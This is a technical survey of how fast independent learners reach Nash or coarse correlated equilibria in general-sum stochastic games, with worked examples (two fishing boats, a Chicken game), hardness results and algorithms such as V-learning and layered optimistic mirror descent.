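# How fast independent policy learners reach Nash equilibrium in general-sum stochastic games with unknown transitions

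## The game, the learners and what counts as convergence

A stochastic game, or Markov game, models several decision-makers who act repeatedly in an environment that their actions change. At each step, every player picks an action and receives a reward, and the environment moves at random to its next state. The current state and the players' joint action (all their choices together) determine the rewards and the probability of each next state. Lloyd Shapley introduced the model in the early 1950s. With one player it becomes a Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning, and with one state it becomes an ordinary game played repeatedly. Its uses include modeling transmitters that share a radio channel, households that buy and store electricity on one grid, and job owners who compete for the same machines.

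In a general-sum game, the players' rewards may conflict, agree, or partly agree. The usual notion of a stable outcome is a Nash equilibrium, a profile of policies, one per player, from which no player can gain by changing only its own policy. Suppose each player adjusts its policy from its own experience, with no coordination and without knowing how the environment responds to actions. Do the players approach a Nash equilibrium, and how much experience does that take?

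No fast method is likely to work for every general-sum stochastic game, because finding a Nash equilibrium in these games is PPAD-hard. This means it is at least as hard as finding one in a general finite game, for which nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm. The known rates therefore apply to particular classes of game. They are also hard to compare, because researchers define convergence in several ways and count different things when they report how long it takes.

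### Two boats on one lake

Two boats fish one lake. The game has two states, a full stock of fish and a low one. Each season, each boat fishes lightly or heavily. With a full stock, a boat earns 3 for fishing lightly and 4 for fishing heavily, and 1 less in either case if the other boat fishes heavily. With a low stock, both earn nothing. A full stock runs low by the next season with probability 0.1 if both boats fish lightly, 0.5 if one fishes heavily, and 0.9 if both do. A low stock recovers with probability 0.5 whatever the boats do. These probabilities make up the game's transition kernel.

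A stationary policy is a fixed rule that sets action probabilities using only the current state. In the lake example, it is a single number, the probability of fishing heavily when the stock is full. Qin and Etesami (2023) note in *Scalable and Independent Learning of Nash Equilibrium Policies in n-Player Stochastic Games* that policies that depend on the whole past often require a lot of computation. Like most work on convergence rates, their paper considers only stationary policies.

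Comparing policies requires a single number for each player, and two measures are in use. One is the average reward, the long-run mean per step. If both boats fish lightly, the stock is full in 5/6 of all seasons (it leaves that state with probability 0.1 and returns with probability 0.5), so each boat averages 3 × 5/6 = 2.5. If only boat 1 switches to heavy fishing, the stock is full half the time and boat 1 averages 4 × 1/2 = 2. Switching lowers its average, so light fishing by both is a Nash equilibrium. Heavy fishing by both is also a Nash equilibrium, but a poor one. Each boat averages 15/14, about 1.07, and would average 1 if it alone switched to light fishing.

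One light boat and one heavy boat are not in equilibrium. The heavy boat averages 2 but could average 2.5 by changing only its own policy, and the light boat could likewise raise its average from 1 to 1.07. The larger gain is 0.5, so that is the smallest ε for which the pair is an ε-Nash equilibrium.

The other figure is the discounted reward, in which a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t, for some discount factor γ below 1. Discounting can change which equilibria exist. If the stock starts full and boat 2 fishes lightly, then at γ = 0.9 light fishing gives boat 1 about 25.8 and heavy fishing gives it 22. At γ = 0.5 the values are about 5.6 and 6, so boat 1 switches to heavy fishing and the good equilibrium no longer exists. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, a discounted total can be as large as 1/(1−γ), so an error of 0.1 at γ = 0.99 amounts to only 0.001 per step. A discounted rate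 therefore has to be converted to the per-step scale before it can be compared with an average-reward rate.

(A stationary Nash equilibrium always exists in a discounted game with finitely many states and actions. Average reward takes more care. On the lake every pair of policies keeps the stock moving between both states, so the starting state washes out, and results for average reward usually assume something of this sort.)

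### The problem that each player faces

If boat 2 keeps its policy fixed and fishes heavily with probability q when the stock is full, boat 1 faces an ordinary Markov decision process with two states and two actions. With a full stock, boat 1 earns 3 − q on average from light fishing and 4 − q from heavy fishing, and the stock runs low with probability 0.1 + 0.4q or 0.5 + 0.4q respectively. In any stochastic game, if the other players use fixed stationary policies, averaging the rewards and transition probabilities over their actions in each state gives the remaining player a Markov decision process. The theory of single-agent control then applies, so some stationary policy is optimal, even compared with policies that depend on the past. A test for Nash equilibrium therefore need only consider stationary deviations.

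The difficulty is that q does not hold still. If boat 1 fishes heavily with probability p, its average reward is

(3 + p − q) / (1.2 + 0.8p + 0.8q),

which rises with p when q is above 3/4 and falls with p when q is below 3/4. So as boat 2 learns and its q drifts past 3/4, boat 1's best policy flips from never fishing heavily to always doing so. Nothing announces the change. Boat 1 just finds that its catches have become worse and that the lake runs low more often. Yorulmaz, Aydın and Başar (2026), in *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games*, put an episode number on this decision process for exactly that reason: player i faces one process in episode t and a different one in episode t + 1.

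### What an independent learner sees

An independent learner updates its policy only from the states it sees, its own actions and its own rewards. Daskalakis, Foster and Golowich (2021), in *Independent Policy Gradient Methods for Competitive Reinforcement Learning*, spell this out as a protocol. In each episode every player chooses a policy alone, the players act, and each gets back a record of states, own actions and own rewards, with the opponent's actions left out. They also let a player store only a constant number of past records. Otherwise the players could use their actions as a code, reconstruct the whole game in memory and solve it privately, which would satisfy the letter of the protocol and miss the point. (They concede that this limit is hard to make precise.)

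Yorulmaz and colleagues call their version "radically uncoupled". Players cannot observe one another's policies, losses, value functions or random bits, and they have no shared source of randomness. A boat that knew the reward table could still work out that the other boat had fished heavily if fishing lightly earned it 2 instead of the usual 3. *High-Probability Nash Regret for Decentralized Learning in Markov α-Potential Games* (Etesami, 2026) also rules out this inference, because each player sees the costs it incurs but does not know the cost function.

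The degree of independence varies between results, though. Daskalakis and colleagues' two players must agree beforehand on which of them learns faster, and Qin and Etesami's players need a signal that marks the end of each episode. Some results also let every player see the full state, while in Qin and Etesami's games each player has its own state and sees only that.

None of these learners knows the transition kernel, and there are two ways of coping with that. The first is to estimate it. Qin and Etesami's players count how often each of their own state-action pairs has led to each next state. From the counts they form a confidence set of all the kernels consistent with the data at a chosen error probability, and they search for a good policy among those that fit some kernel in the set. This works because no other player can influence a player's own state in their games, so the kernel each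 player estimates stays fixed. It would fail on the lake, where the other boat's fishing also affects depletion. Suppose boat 1 always fishes lightly, while boat 2 fishes lightly through a hundred seasons of full stock and heavily through the next hundred. Boat 1 will estimate a depletion rate of about 0.3, although the true rate it faced was 0.1 in the first hundred seasons and 0.5 in the second.

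The second way is to learn from returns without estimating the kernel. Daskalakis and colleagues use an estimator called REINFORCE. A player runs one episode, adds up its rewards, and multiplies the total by the sum of the gradients of log π(a|s) over the actions it took. Updating the policy with this estimate makes actions in high-reward episodes more likely. The kernel drops out of the formula because the probability of an episode is a product of policy terms and transition terms, and only the policy terms depend on the parameters the player adjusts. The kernel still matters, since it affects which episodes occur and what rewards they produce. The estimate is noisy. The gradient of log π(a|s) is very large when an action has a tiny probability, so these players must give every action a minimum probability.

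### From one profile to a whole run

The basic yardstick is the Nash gap of a single profile of policies π. Let each player in turn switch to its best response while the others stay put, and record the largest gain:

Gap(π) = max over players i and policies π′ᵢ of [ Vᵢ(π′ᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − Vᵢ(π) ]

Here Vᵢ is player i's value and π₋ᵢ is the other players' policies. The gap is never negative, because a player can always keep its current policy. π is an ε-Nash equilibrium exactly when its gap is at most ε. With one light boat and one heavy boat, the gap is 0.5.

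A learning run produces a sequence of profiles π¹, π², …, πᵀ, and there are several ways to define convergence for this sequence. The most demanding requires the gap of the last iterate, Gap(πᵀ), to shrink to zero as T grows. Players can then stop at any late time, keep their current policies, and be close to equilibrium.

Nash regret is the average of the gaps along the way:

Nash regret = (1/T) × [ Gap(π¹) + … + Gap(πᵀ) ]

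If the gaps shrink to zero, so does their average. The converse fails because occasional large gaps have little effect on the average. For example, a gap of 1 at every hundredth step and 0 elsewhere gives a long-run Nash regret of only 0.01, even though the large gaps keep recurring. Ding, Wei and colleagues (2022) explain in *Independent Policy Gradient for Large-Scale Markov Potential Games* that if the average is at most ε, the best profile in the run has a gap of at most ε and is therefore an ε-Nash equilibrium.

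If the gap averages ε over the profiles played, at least one profile is an ε-Nash equilibrium, but an independent learner cannot identify it without knowing the gaps. The players can instead stop at a random time. At least half of the profiles must have a gap of 2ε or less, so if all players stop at the same time, they reach a 2ε-Nash equilibrium with probability at least one half. Ding and colleagues define equilibrium from every starting state but measure Nash regret from a distribution ρ over starting states, so a gap that averages ε over ρ could be as large as ε/ρ(s) when play starts in an unlikely state s.

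The averaged gap moves the maximum outside the average. Each player now has to name one deviation and hold it against the entire run:

averaged gap = max over fixed π′ of (1/T) × Σₜ Σᵢ [ Vᵢ(π′ᵢ, πᵗ₋ᵢ) − Vᵢ(πᵗ) ]

Qin and Etesami call this the averaged Nikaido-Isoda gap and describe it as a weaker distance. It is weaker because a fixed deviation cannot change when the opponents' policies do. If boat 2 alternates between long spells of light and heavy fishing, boat 1's best response alternates too, and no single policy is right in both kinds of spell. The averaged gap can also be negative, unlike a Nash gap. Because the formula sums over players, one player's negative term could offset another's positive one, so Qin and Etesami bound each player's term separately. Learning theorists call one player's term external regret, and a player has "no regret" if its external regret per round tends to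 zero or below.

A coarse correlated equilibrium describes the same property as a condition on the distribution of joint actions. The textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) gives the standard description, in which a coordinator draws a joint action from a known distribution and recommends to each player its own part. Before the draw, each player either commits to following the recommendation or chooses one fixed action to play instead. The distribution is a coarse correlated equilibrium if no player prefers a fixed action to committing. If the coordinator draws a round at random from the players' own history, a player's expected gain from the best fixed action is its external regret per round. *Convergence of Regret Matching in Potential Games and Constrained Optimization* (2025) states that in one-state games, average play is an ε-coarse correlated equilibrium with ε no larger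 than the highest regret of any player divided by T.

In a stochastic game, it also matters which fixed deviations count. Etesami (2026), in *Fully Online Decentralized Learning in Stochastic Games with Unknown Independent Chains*, compares play with stationary deviations. Yorulmaz and colleagues also allow deviations that depend on history, which is a harder test. History doesn't help a deviator against a single stationary profile, but if the profile is drawn at random from many, the deviator can watch for a while, guess which one was drawn and respond to it.

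### A game with one state

A small example shows how far apart these measures can be. Two players choose C or D once per round, with these payoffs (the row player's first):

| | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| **C** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **D** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

The game is a version of Chicken. Suppose the players repeat the cycle CC, CD, DC, CD, DC, so that CC makes up one fifth of play, CD and DC make up two fifths each, and DD never happens.

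Each player averages (6 + 2 + 7 + 2 + 7)/5 = 4.8. The opponent plays C in three of the five rounds, so always choosing C would have averaged 3/5 × 6 + 2/5 × 2 = 4.4, and always choosing D would have averaged 3/5 × 7 = 4.2. Even the best fixed deviation loses 0.4, so neither player has any regret, and their average play is an exact coarse correlated equilibrium.

The Nash gap, by contrast, is zero at CD and DC, which are both Nash equilibria of the one-round game. At CC the gap is 1, because either player could gain 1 by moving to D. The gap returns to 1 every fifth round, so the last iterate never settles and the Nash regret stays at 1/5 × 1 = 0.2 however long the players continue.

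Having each player keep its average strategy, which plays C with probability 3/5, does not work either. The players now choose independently, so they play DD in 16% of rounds, which never happened before, and each averages only 4.32. A player who switched to C permanently would get 4.4, so the gap is 0.08. The players' choices had been correlated over time, and averaging each strategy separately removes that correlation. The same thing happens if each player privately draws a past round and repeats its own action from it. Only a shared draw would keep the pairs of actions together. *Multiplicative Optimism for Constant Regret in Games* (2026) traces the general problem to the same source. Players who randomise independently within every round produce a product distribution each time, but the average of these distributions need not be one. According to *The Economics of No-regret Learning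 Algorithms* (2026), the Nash equilibria are exactly the coarse correlated equilibria in which the players act independently, so independence is the only property missing.

Two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, avoid this problem. MacQueen (2023), in *A Proof that Coarse Correlated Equilibrium Implies Nash Equilibrium*, shows that in such a game the players' separate average strategies in an ε-coarse correlated equilibrium form a 2ε-Nash equilibrium, so discarding the correlation at most doubles the approximation error.

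Averaging policies has a further problem in games with more than one state, because value is not linear in the policy. Suppose boat 2 always fishes lightly. If boat 1 fishes lightly for half of a very long run and heavily for the other half, it averages (2.5 + 2)/2 = 2.25. If it instead tosses a coin every season to choose between the two, it averages about 2.19. Occupancy measures, which record the share of time a player spends on each state-action pair, restore linearity in some games.

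### Counting updates and counting samples

Iteration complexity is the number of policy updates the players need to reach accuracy ε, usually assuming they are given exact gradients or values. Sample complexity is the number of steps or episodes they must observe when they have to estimate everything from play. Ding and colleagues give both for Markov potential games, in which one common function, the potential, tracks every player's incentives. With exact gradients, their method takes on the order of 1/ε² updates. Their sample-based version with linear function approximation takes on the order of 1/ε⁵ samples. At ε = 0.1, constants aside, that is 100 updates and 100,000 samples.

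Yorulmaz and colleagues use two feedback models. Under full feedback, each player learns the exact value of every action in every state after each episode and updates its policy at once. Under partial feedback, each player gets only its own record of the episode. Each update then takes more episodes, because all players must keep their policies fixed for a whole block of episodes and average what they earned after each state and action before updating.

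Many results come as a bound on an average gap after T rounds, and turning that into a sample count is a matter of solving for T. If the average gap is at most C × T^(−a), it falls to ε once T reaches (C/ε)^(1/a). An average gap of T^(−1/4) thus means about ε^(−4) samples. Small changes in the exponent are expensive:

| Average gap after T samples | Samples for accuracy ε | At ε = 0.1, with C = 1 | Extra factor when ε halves |
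|---|---|---|---|
| T^(−1/2) | ε^(−2) | 100 | 4 |
| T^(−1/4) | ε^(−4) | 10,000 | 16 |
| T^(−1/5) | ε^(−5) | 100,000 | 32 |
| T^(−2/15) | ε^(−7.5) | about 32 million | about 181 |

The constant C, which depends on the numbers of players, states and actions, is raised to the same power. At a rate of T^(−1/4), doubling C means that sixteen times as many samples are needed to reach the same accuracy.

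The conversion is safe only when T counts samples and the bound is on the average gap. Some papers report the sum of the gaps instead. Etesami's paper on α-potential games cites a Nash regret of order T^(4/5) from Dong and colleagues, which becomes T^(−1/5) after division by T. Other papers count episodes. Qin and Etesami need on the order of 1/ε² episodes for a small averaged gap, but an episode ends only when every player has visited all of its own state-action pairs, which can take a long time. Some bounds also include terms that do not shrink as T grows. Etesami's bounds for α-potential games consist of a term that decays with T plus fixed terms, one of them for bias in the players' estimates. If the fixed terms add up to 0.05, more data cannot bring the bound down to 0.01.

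### States that the data rarely cover

A player who has learned mostly from one part of the state space may be wrong about the rest, and a deviation may lead there. The mismatch coefficient measures this problem as the largest ratio, over all states, of how often a comparison policy visits a state to how often the data cover it.

Suppose both boats have been fishing lightly, so their data cover the full state 5/6 of the time and the low state 1/6. Boat 1 is considering heavy fishing, which would put the lake in each state half the time. The ratio of the new frequency to the old is (1/2)/(5/6) = 0.6 for the full state and (1/2)/(1/6) = 3 for the low state, so the mismatch coefficient for this comparison is 3. If boat 1's value estimates are off by 1 in the low state and exact in the full state, the average error is 1/6 over its data but three times that, 1/2, under heavy fishing. If light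 fishing depleted the lake with probability 0.001 instead of 0.1, the data would cover the low state only 0.2% of the time and the coefficient would be about 250.

Definitions of the coefficient differ in which policies they include. Ding and colleagues take the worst case over all joint policies, relative to a chosen distribution over states. The coefficient is at most S if that distribution is uniform over S states, and infinite if it gives zero probability to a state that some policy can reach. Daskalakis and colleagues require good coverage of only one best response to each opponent policy. They give a five-state game in which their coefficient is finite but the worst case over all pairs of policies is infinite.

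Convergence bounds typically contain the coefficient as a factor, often raised to some power, so a rate with a good exponent can still be useless in a game with hard-to-reach states. Etesami's bounds for α-potential games don't contain the coefficient. They rely on a coverage assumption, meaning that play reaches each state within a set number of steps with at least some minimum probability, as long as every player keeps a minimum probability on every action. If a state is hard to reach, the number of steps is large or the probability of reaching it is small.

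## Games with no special structure

A stochastic game with one state is a repeated matrix game, in which each player has a table with one payoff for every joint action. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), a survey of links between game theory and reinforcement learning, points out that finding equilibria of stochastic games is therefore at least as hard as finding equilibria of matrix games. Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Christos Papadimitriou proved that computing a Nash equilibrium of a matrix game is PPAD-hard. In *Hardness of Independent Learning and Sparse Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games*, Foster, Golowich and Kakade (2023) rely on the two-player form of this result, in which the problem stays PPAD-hard when each player has n actions and the answer may be off by n^(−c), for any fixed c > 0.

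PPAD is the class of search problems that translate efficiently into the following puzzle. The points are all strings of m bits, and arrows join some of them, with at most one arrow into each point and at most one out. A short program computes the neighbors of any point. The all-zero string has an arrow out and none in, so it starts a line that must end somewhere. The task is to find an endpoint other than the all-zero string. Following the arrows always works, but the line may run through most of the 2^m points, and nobody knows a shortcut that always works. A problem is PPAD-hard if the puzzle translates efficiently into it. Finding Nash equilibria is PPAD-hard, so a fast method for it would also solve the puzzle fast.

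The hardness of computing equilibria also limits independent learners. Suppose that such learners reached an ε-Nash equilibrium of every two-player matrix game in a number of rounds polynomial in n and 1/ε, with polynomial computation per round. Anyone with the payoff tables could then simulate both learners, use the tables to supply their payoffs, and obtain the equilibrium. With ε = 1/n, this would solve a PPAD-hard problem in polynomial time. So if PPAD-hard problems have no polynomial-time algorithm, no such learners exist. The same argument applies to any class of stochastic games that includes all matrix games, including games in which each player controls a separate chain of states.

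The argument does not rule out a learner that needs few samples but a very long computation. A centralized learner can be like this. Jin, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *V-Learning*, cite a method that learns Nash equilibria of general-sum games in about H⁴S²A/ε² episodes, where H is the number of steps in an episode, S the number of states and A the number of joint actions. Its computation is inefficient, but its sample count is polynomial with two or three players. Independent learners have no central place to pool their data, so how much information they must exchange also matters.

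### Learners with unlimited computing power

Uncoupled dynamics are learning rules in which a player may use its own payoff table and everything it has seen, but not the other players' payoffs. Independent learners also follow uncoupled dynamics, but they do not see even their own payoff table. According to Babichenko and Rubinstein (2016), in *Communication complexity of approximate Nash equilibria*, several uncoupled dynamics are known to converge to approximate Nash equilibria. One of them is close to exhaustive search, in which players try out profiles on a fine grid until nobody wants to move. How fast uncoupled dynamics could converge was an open question.

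Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm related the number of rounds an uncoupled dynamic needs to the amount of communication needed to find an equilibrium. Suppose Alice and Bob each know only their own payoff table and want to find an equilibrium by exchanging messages. They can run any uncoupled dynamic by announcing their actions each round, which takes about log N bits for a player with N actions. If the dynamic converges in R rounds, they have found an equilibrium using about R log N bits. A lower bound on the bits any protocol needs therefore gives a lower bound on the rounds any uncoupled dynamic needs, no matter how much computation each player does.

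Sergiu Hart and Yishay Mansour used this for games with many players and two actions each. According to *Query Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibria* (2013), they concluded that with n players, no uncoupled dynamic reaches a pure or an exact mixed equilibrium in fewer than exp(cn) steps, for some constant c. As *On the Communication Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibria* (2013) explains, the bound for mixed equilibria uses a game whose solution has probabilities with exponentially long descriptions. A learner that only needs an ε-Nash equilibrium could round those probabilities, so the argument would no longer apply.

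Babichenko and Rubinstein proved that two players with N actions each must, in the worst case, exchange at least N^c bits to find an approximate Nash equilibrium at a constant ε, for some constant c > 0. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) explains that this bound rules out convergence in fewer than polynomially many rounds. Göös and Rubinstein then raised the exponent almost to 2 in *Near-Optimal Communication Lower Bounds for Approximate Nash Equilibria* (2018). A payoff table has N² entries, so in the worst case the players can do little better than have one send the other a whole table. By contrast, players who run standard no-regret algorithms approach a coarse correlated equilibrium in a number of rounds that grows only with log N.

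For two players, these bounds rule out the very fast convergence that no-regret learning gives for the weaker target, but because N² is polynomial, they do not rule out a polynomial rate to Nash equilibrium. Only the PPAD argument rules out a polynomial rate, and it depends on a widely believed but unproved assumption about computation.

### A weaker target that becomes hard

Since Nash equilibria are intractable to compute in general, the natural fallback is the coarse correlated equilibrium, in which no player gains by committing in advance to one fixed deviation. Such an equilibrium is easy to find in a matrix game. A linear program computes one exactly, and no-regret learners reach one approximately as a by-product of minimizing their own regret.

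With several states, the difficulty depends on the form of policy required. The simplest form is stationary, meaning that each state has a fixed distribution over joint actions, from which the players draw afresh at each visit. Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang (2022), in *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games*, proved that finding even an approximate equilibrium of this form is PPAD-hard. This holds even with two players, a discount factor of 1/2 and a constant error, if the equilibrium condition must be met from every starting state. If the condition must be met only on average over starting states, their proof needs either an error that shrinks like 1/S, where S is the number of states, or the "PCP for PPAD" conjecture that satisfying even most of the constraints in a certain kind of circuit is hard.

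The proof uses turn-based games, in which only one player's action matters in each state. This leaves no actions to correlate, so every coarse correlated equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium. Coarse correlated equilibria are usually easier to find, but in these games they are just as hard to find as Nash equilibria. The proof then constructs a game that behaves like a circuit. The probability of playing action 1 in a state represents the value on a wire, and rewards and transitions are set so that any player who deviates from the circuit's rules gets a lower payoff.

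*The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games* (Farina, Kontogiannis and colleagues, 2026) shows that the hardness does not come entirely from the collapse into Nash equilibrium, as it might have in that construction. It uses games in which one player, the controller, determines all the transitions while both players affect rewards. Equilibria in these games can be truly correlated, and finding a stationary one is still PPAD-complete.

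Farina and colleagues build a logical NOT gate from the states of a game. In every state, the other player receives 1 for matching the controller's action, and the controller receives 1 when the other player chooses action 1. To make state v hold the opposite value of state u, they let the controller's action 0 in v lead to u and its action 1 lead to a state that gives it 1/2 per step forever. If the other player mostly chooses 0 in u, then u is worth at most about 0.30 per step to the controller (with a discount factor of 1/16), so the controller prefers the 1/2 and chooses 1 in v. If the other player mostly chooses 1 in u, then u is worth at least about 0.70 and the controller chooses 0 in v. In both cases the other player copies the controller in v, so v takes the opposite value of u. They connect many such gates in loops so that any equilibrium of the game solves a PPAD-complete circuit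 problem.

In the same class of games, the difficulty also depends on the kind of equilibrium sought. Farina and colleagues note that no-regret learning is efficient when one player controls the transitions. The controller's reward is linear in its occupancy measure, so it can run an ordinary online algorithm over occupancy measures while the others learn against it. The average of the resulting play is a coarse correlated equilibrium in which the players draw a profile of stationary policies once, at the start, and keep it, which correlates their actions across states. Finding an equilibrium in which they draw again at every visit to a state is PPAD-hard.

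Allowing nonstationary policies, which can depend on the step number as well as the state, also helps. If the game is known, one can then compute a coarse correlated equilibrium in polynomial time by working backward from the last step. Each state at that step is a matrix game, and the values of its equilibrium serve as payoffs for the step before. But the players here do not know the game and have no device that draws joint actions for them.

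### Why independent no-regret learning fails

Matrix games need no such device. If each player keeps its own regret low, the history of play is the equilibrium. Foster and colleagues found that no efficient algorithm can achieve the same in stochastic games with episodes of H steps, even if every player runs it. This requirement is mild because the algorithm only has to cope with copies of itself, not with hostile opponents.

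Foster and colleagues study the simpler problem of finding a sparse equilibrium, which is an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium described by a short list of product profiles, in which players randomize independently. Independent learners produce one product profile per episode because they choose their policies separately. If every player's regret over T episodes is at most εT, the uniform distribution over the T profiles is an ε-coarse correlated equilibrium. Foster and colleagues show that finding a sparse equilibrium by any means is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium of a matrix game, even when the algorithm is given the whole game and controls all the players.

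In the game of Chicken from the previous section, a list with one CC, two CDs and two DCs gave each player 4.8 on average, and no fixed action did better. If the players instead draw one of these five profiles and repeat it for a long episode, the row player can gain by ignoring its own part and responding to the column player's first move. Three times out of five, the column player plays C, so the row player switches to D and earns 7 per step from then on. Otherwise, the row player plays C and earns 2 per step. This averages 5.0 per step, 0.2 more than following the draw.

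The 0.2 is exactly the Nash regret of that cycle of play. A deviator who can work out which profile came up gets its best response to each profile separately, and that is what the Nash gap measures. In a long episode, then, the averaged gap against history-dependent deviations turns into something close to Nash regret, and the weaker target stops being weaker. The full reduction makes this precise:

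1. Take any two-player matrix game with n actions per player. Build a stochastic game that plays it n times in each episode, with rewards divided by n. The state records the last joint action, so both players can see it.
2. Run the supposed algorithm on this game to get a list of T product profiles that forms an ε-coarse correlated equilibrium.
3. Imagine a deviator who knows the list but not which profile came up. It gives all T profiles equal weight, and after each step multiplies each profile's weight by the probability that this profile gave to the opponent's observed action. Its forecast of the opponent's next action is the weighted average of the T profiles' predictions.
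4. Let the deviator play a best response to this forecast at every step. If the profiles were far from Nash equilibrium at a constant share of the steps, at least one player would gain substantially by deviating in this way. In an ε-coarse correlated equilibrium, nobody can.
5. So at some step, in some state, some profile on the list must be an approximate Nash equilibrium of the original matrix game. Check every combination of profile, state and step, and keep the best.

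The forecast in step 3 comes from Vovk's aggregating algorithm, and its error limits how long the list can be. For a list of T profiles, the forecasting errors (measured as relative entropy) add up to at most log T in expectation, however long the episode lasts. If the list has 1,000 profiles, log T is about 6.9, so over 1,000 steps the average error is at most 0.0069 per step, and the predicted probabilities are off by at most about 0.06 on average. The reduction fails only if the list is exponentially long, and no learner that plays the profiles one by one could finish such a list in polynomial time.

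This version covers two players whose policies depend on the current state and step, and it assumes that PPAD-hard problems have no polynomial-time algorithm. If policies may depend on the whole history, players can punish anyone who leaves an agreed pattern, as in the tit-for-tat strategies of repeated games, and so sustain play that is far from any Nash equilibrium of the matrix game. Foster and colleagues prevent this by adding a third player, a "kibitzer", following earlier work by Christian Borgs and colleagues. The kibitzer names one of the other players and suggests an action. It earns whatever that player would gain by switching to the suggestion, and that player loses the same amount. The others can't punish the kibitzer, because it can always find advice worth at least zero, so it can profit whenever they are far from equilibrium. The three-player version needs a slightly stronger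 assumption, which also rules out randomized polynomial-time algorithms. The case of two players with history-dependent policies remains open, and its hardness can't be assumed, because an efficient algorithm exists for finding Nash equilibria of two-player repeated games.

A third result requires no computational assumptions. In an unknown game with m players, any algorithm needs a number of queries exponential in m to produce a low-regret list, unless the list is exponentially long. This holds even if each query returns the exact rewards and transition probabilities for any chosen state and joint action, which is far more information than an independent learner gets. For a fixed number of players, the bound does not rule out learning from polynomially many samples, since that many are enough to estimate the entire game.

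The results above concern deviations that may use the history of the episode. Foster and colleagues report that Liad Erez and colleagues found an algorithm for a known game whose total regret grows only as T^(3/4), or T^(−1/4) on average, when deviations may depend only on the state and step. Yorulmaz and colleagues describe the result more narrowly, as covering players who affect one another's losses but not one another's transitions. How much this restriction on deviations weakens the guarantee depends on the game. In one example from Foster and colleagues, an opponent tosses a coin at the first of two steps and repeats the outcome at the second. The player earns 1/2 at the first step if the coin shows 1, and 1/2 at the second step if it matches the opponent. Every policy that ignores the history earns 1/2 on average, while a player who remembers its first reward knows the coin's outcome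 and can earn 3/4 on average.

### What shared randomness makes possible

Two algorithms learn coarse correlated equilibria of general-sum stochastic games from polynomially many samples, and both depend on random bits that all players can see.

In V-learning, which Jin and colleagues present in its general form, each player keeps a value estimate and a separate bandit algorithm for every state and step. A bandit algorithm chooses actions using only the rewards of the actions it has already taken, and keeps its regret low against any fixed action. After each step, the player treats its reward plus the estimated value of the next state as the payoff of its action, and uses that payoff to update both the bandit algorithm and the value estimate. Players learn without communicating. To reach an ε-coarse correlated equilibrium, they need on the order of H⁵SA/ε² episodes, up to logarithmic factors,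 where A is now the largest number of actions any one player has. With ten players and ten actions each, A is 10, whereas a table of joint actions would have 10 billion entries for each state. The number of episodes is within a factor of about H² of the known lower bound, H³SA/ε².

The equilibrium, however, is a policy that the players assemble after learning, not their play during it. They draw a past episode at random, and each time they reach a state, they draw an earlier visit to that state, jump to the episode in which it happened, and play as they played then. The shared bits make all of them jump to the same episode. Foster and colleagues show that if PPAD-hard problems have no polynomial-time algorithm, the learning phase cannot have low regret for every player. They also calculate that the assembled policy amounts to a list of exponentially many product profiles, so it does not contradict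 their hardness result.

SPoCMAR, from Daskalakis and colleagues, produces a policy that is simpler to carry out because it depends only on the state and the step. The algorithm runs in stages, each of which works backwards from the last step. At each step, the players run bandit algorithms in every state. To get to those states, they follow policies from earlier stages that are known to reach them. The algorithm treats states that no policy has yet reached often enough as giving the maximum reward, which encourages the players to explore, and it stops when a stage finds no new states. It needs about H¹⁰S³A/ε³ episodes.

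The policies from earlier stages are correlated, so SPoCMAR needs shared random bits both during learning and afterwards. Each player remembers the action it took at each past visit to a state. A shared random number picks one of those visits, and every player repeats its action from that visit. Daskalakis and colleagues put the requirement at roughly H⁷S³A/ε³ shared bits.

Foster and colleagues argue that a common source of random bits changes the problem completely. With shared bits, players can spend the first T^(2/3) episodes on V-learning and play the resulting policy in the rest, for a total regret of order T^(2/3). Any method for computing a coarse correlated equilibrium can then be turned into a no-regret method in much the same way. Because the equilibrium is correlated, this does not bring the players any closer to a Nash equilibrium.

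### Layered mirror descent

Yorulmaz and colleagues use no shared bits. Their players are independent throughout, the game is general-sum, and the play itself has low regret against history-dependent deviations. Learning is slow, as the hardness results imply it must be.

The method runs a separate copy of mirror descent for every player, state and step. Mirror descent shifts probability towards actions with lower estimated cost, while a distance penalty keeps the new policy near the old one. This version is "optimistic" because, before each episode, the player takes an extra trial step assuming the costs will be the same as last time. If everyone's policy changes slowly, that assumption is nearly right, and only the changes add to the players' regret. The distance penalty is a smoothed form of entropy that stays bounded even when some action has probability zero.

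Learning is difficult here because a deviation changes how often the player visits each state. The regret against a deviation is therefore a sum of the regrets in the states, weighted by how often the deviator visits each one. The player cannot observe these weights, and they drift as the other players change their behavior earlier in the episode.

Yorulmaz and colleagues control the drift by using much lower learning rates for the early steps of an episode than for the late ones, so the earlier policies stay almost fixed while the later ones adapt. The learning rate at step h is η_h = η₀ × T^(−α_h), with α_h = (3(H − h) + 1)/(3H + 1). For H = 5 and T = 100,000, policies at the first step move about 5,600 times more slowly than policies at the fifth.

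The final rate follows from this with a little algebra. Call the target accuracy r and ignore constants. The proof needs three things:

- The last step's rate must satisfy η_H³ ≤ r, so that the optimistic guesses are good enough.
- Each step must learn slower than the next by a factor of r, so that the weights drift slowly enough.
- The first step must still have time to learn, which requires 1/(η₁T) ≤ r.

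Setting all of these to equality gives η_H = r^(1/3), then η₁ = r^(H − 2/3), and finally T = r^(−(H + 1/3)). Solved for r, the average regret after T episodes is of order

T^(−3/(3H+1)).

Each additional step in the episode thus multiplies the number of episodes needed by 1/ε. The table omits constants and uses ε = 0.1. The third column assumes full feedback (exact values), and the last column assumes partial feedback (each learner has only its own records).

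| Steps per episode, H | Power of 1/ε with exact values | Episodes with exact values | Episodes with own records only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4/3 | about 20 | about 2 × 10⁴ |
| 2 | 7/3 | about 200 | about 2 × 10⁵ |
| 5 | 16/3 | about 2 × 10⁵ | about 2 × 10⁸ |
| 10 | 31/3 | about 2 × 10¹⁰ | about 2 × 10¹³ |

By the same calculation, V-learning needs 100 episodes for any H. The difference is the number of extra episodes that learners need without shared randomness, at least with the best method so far.

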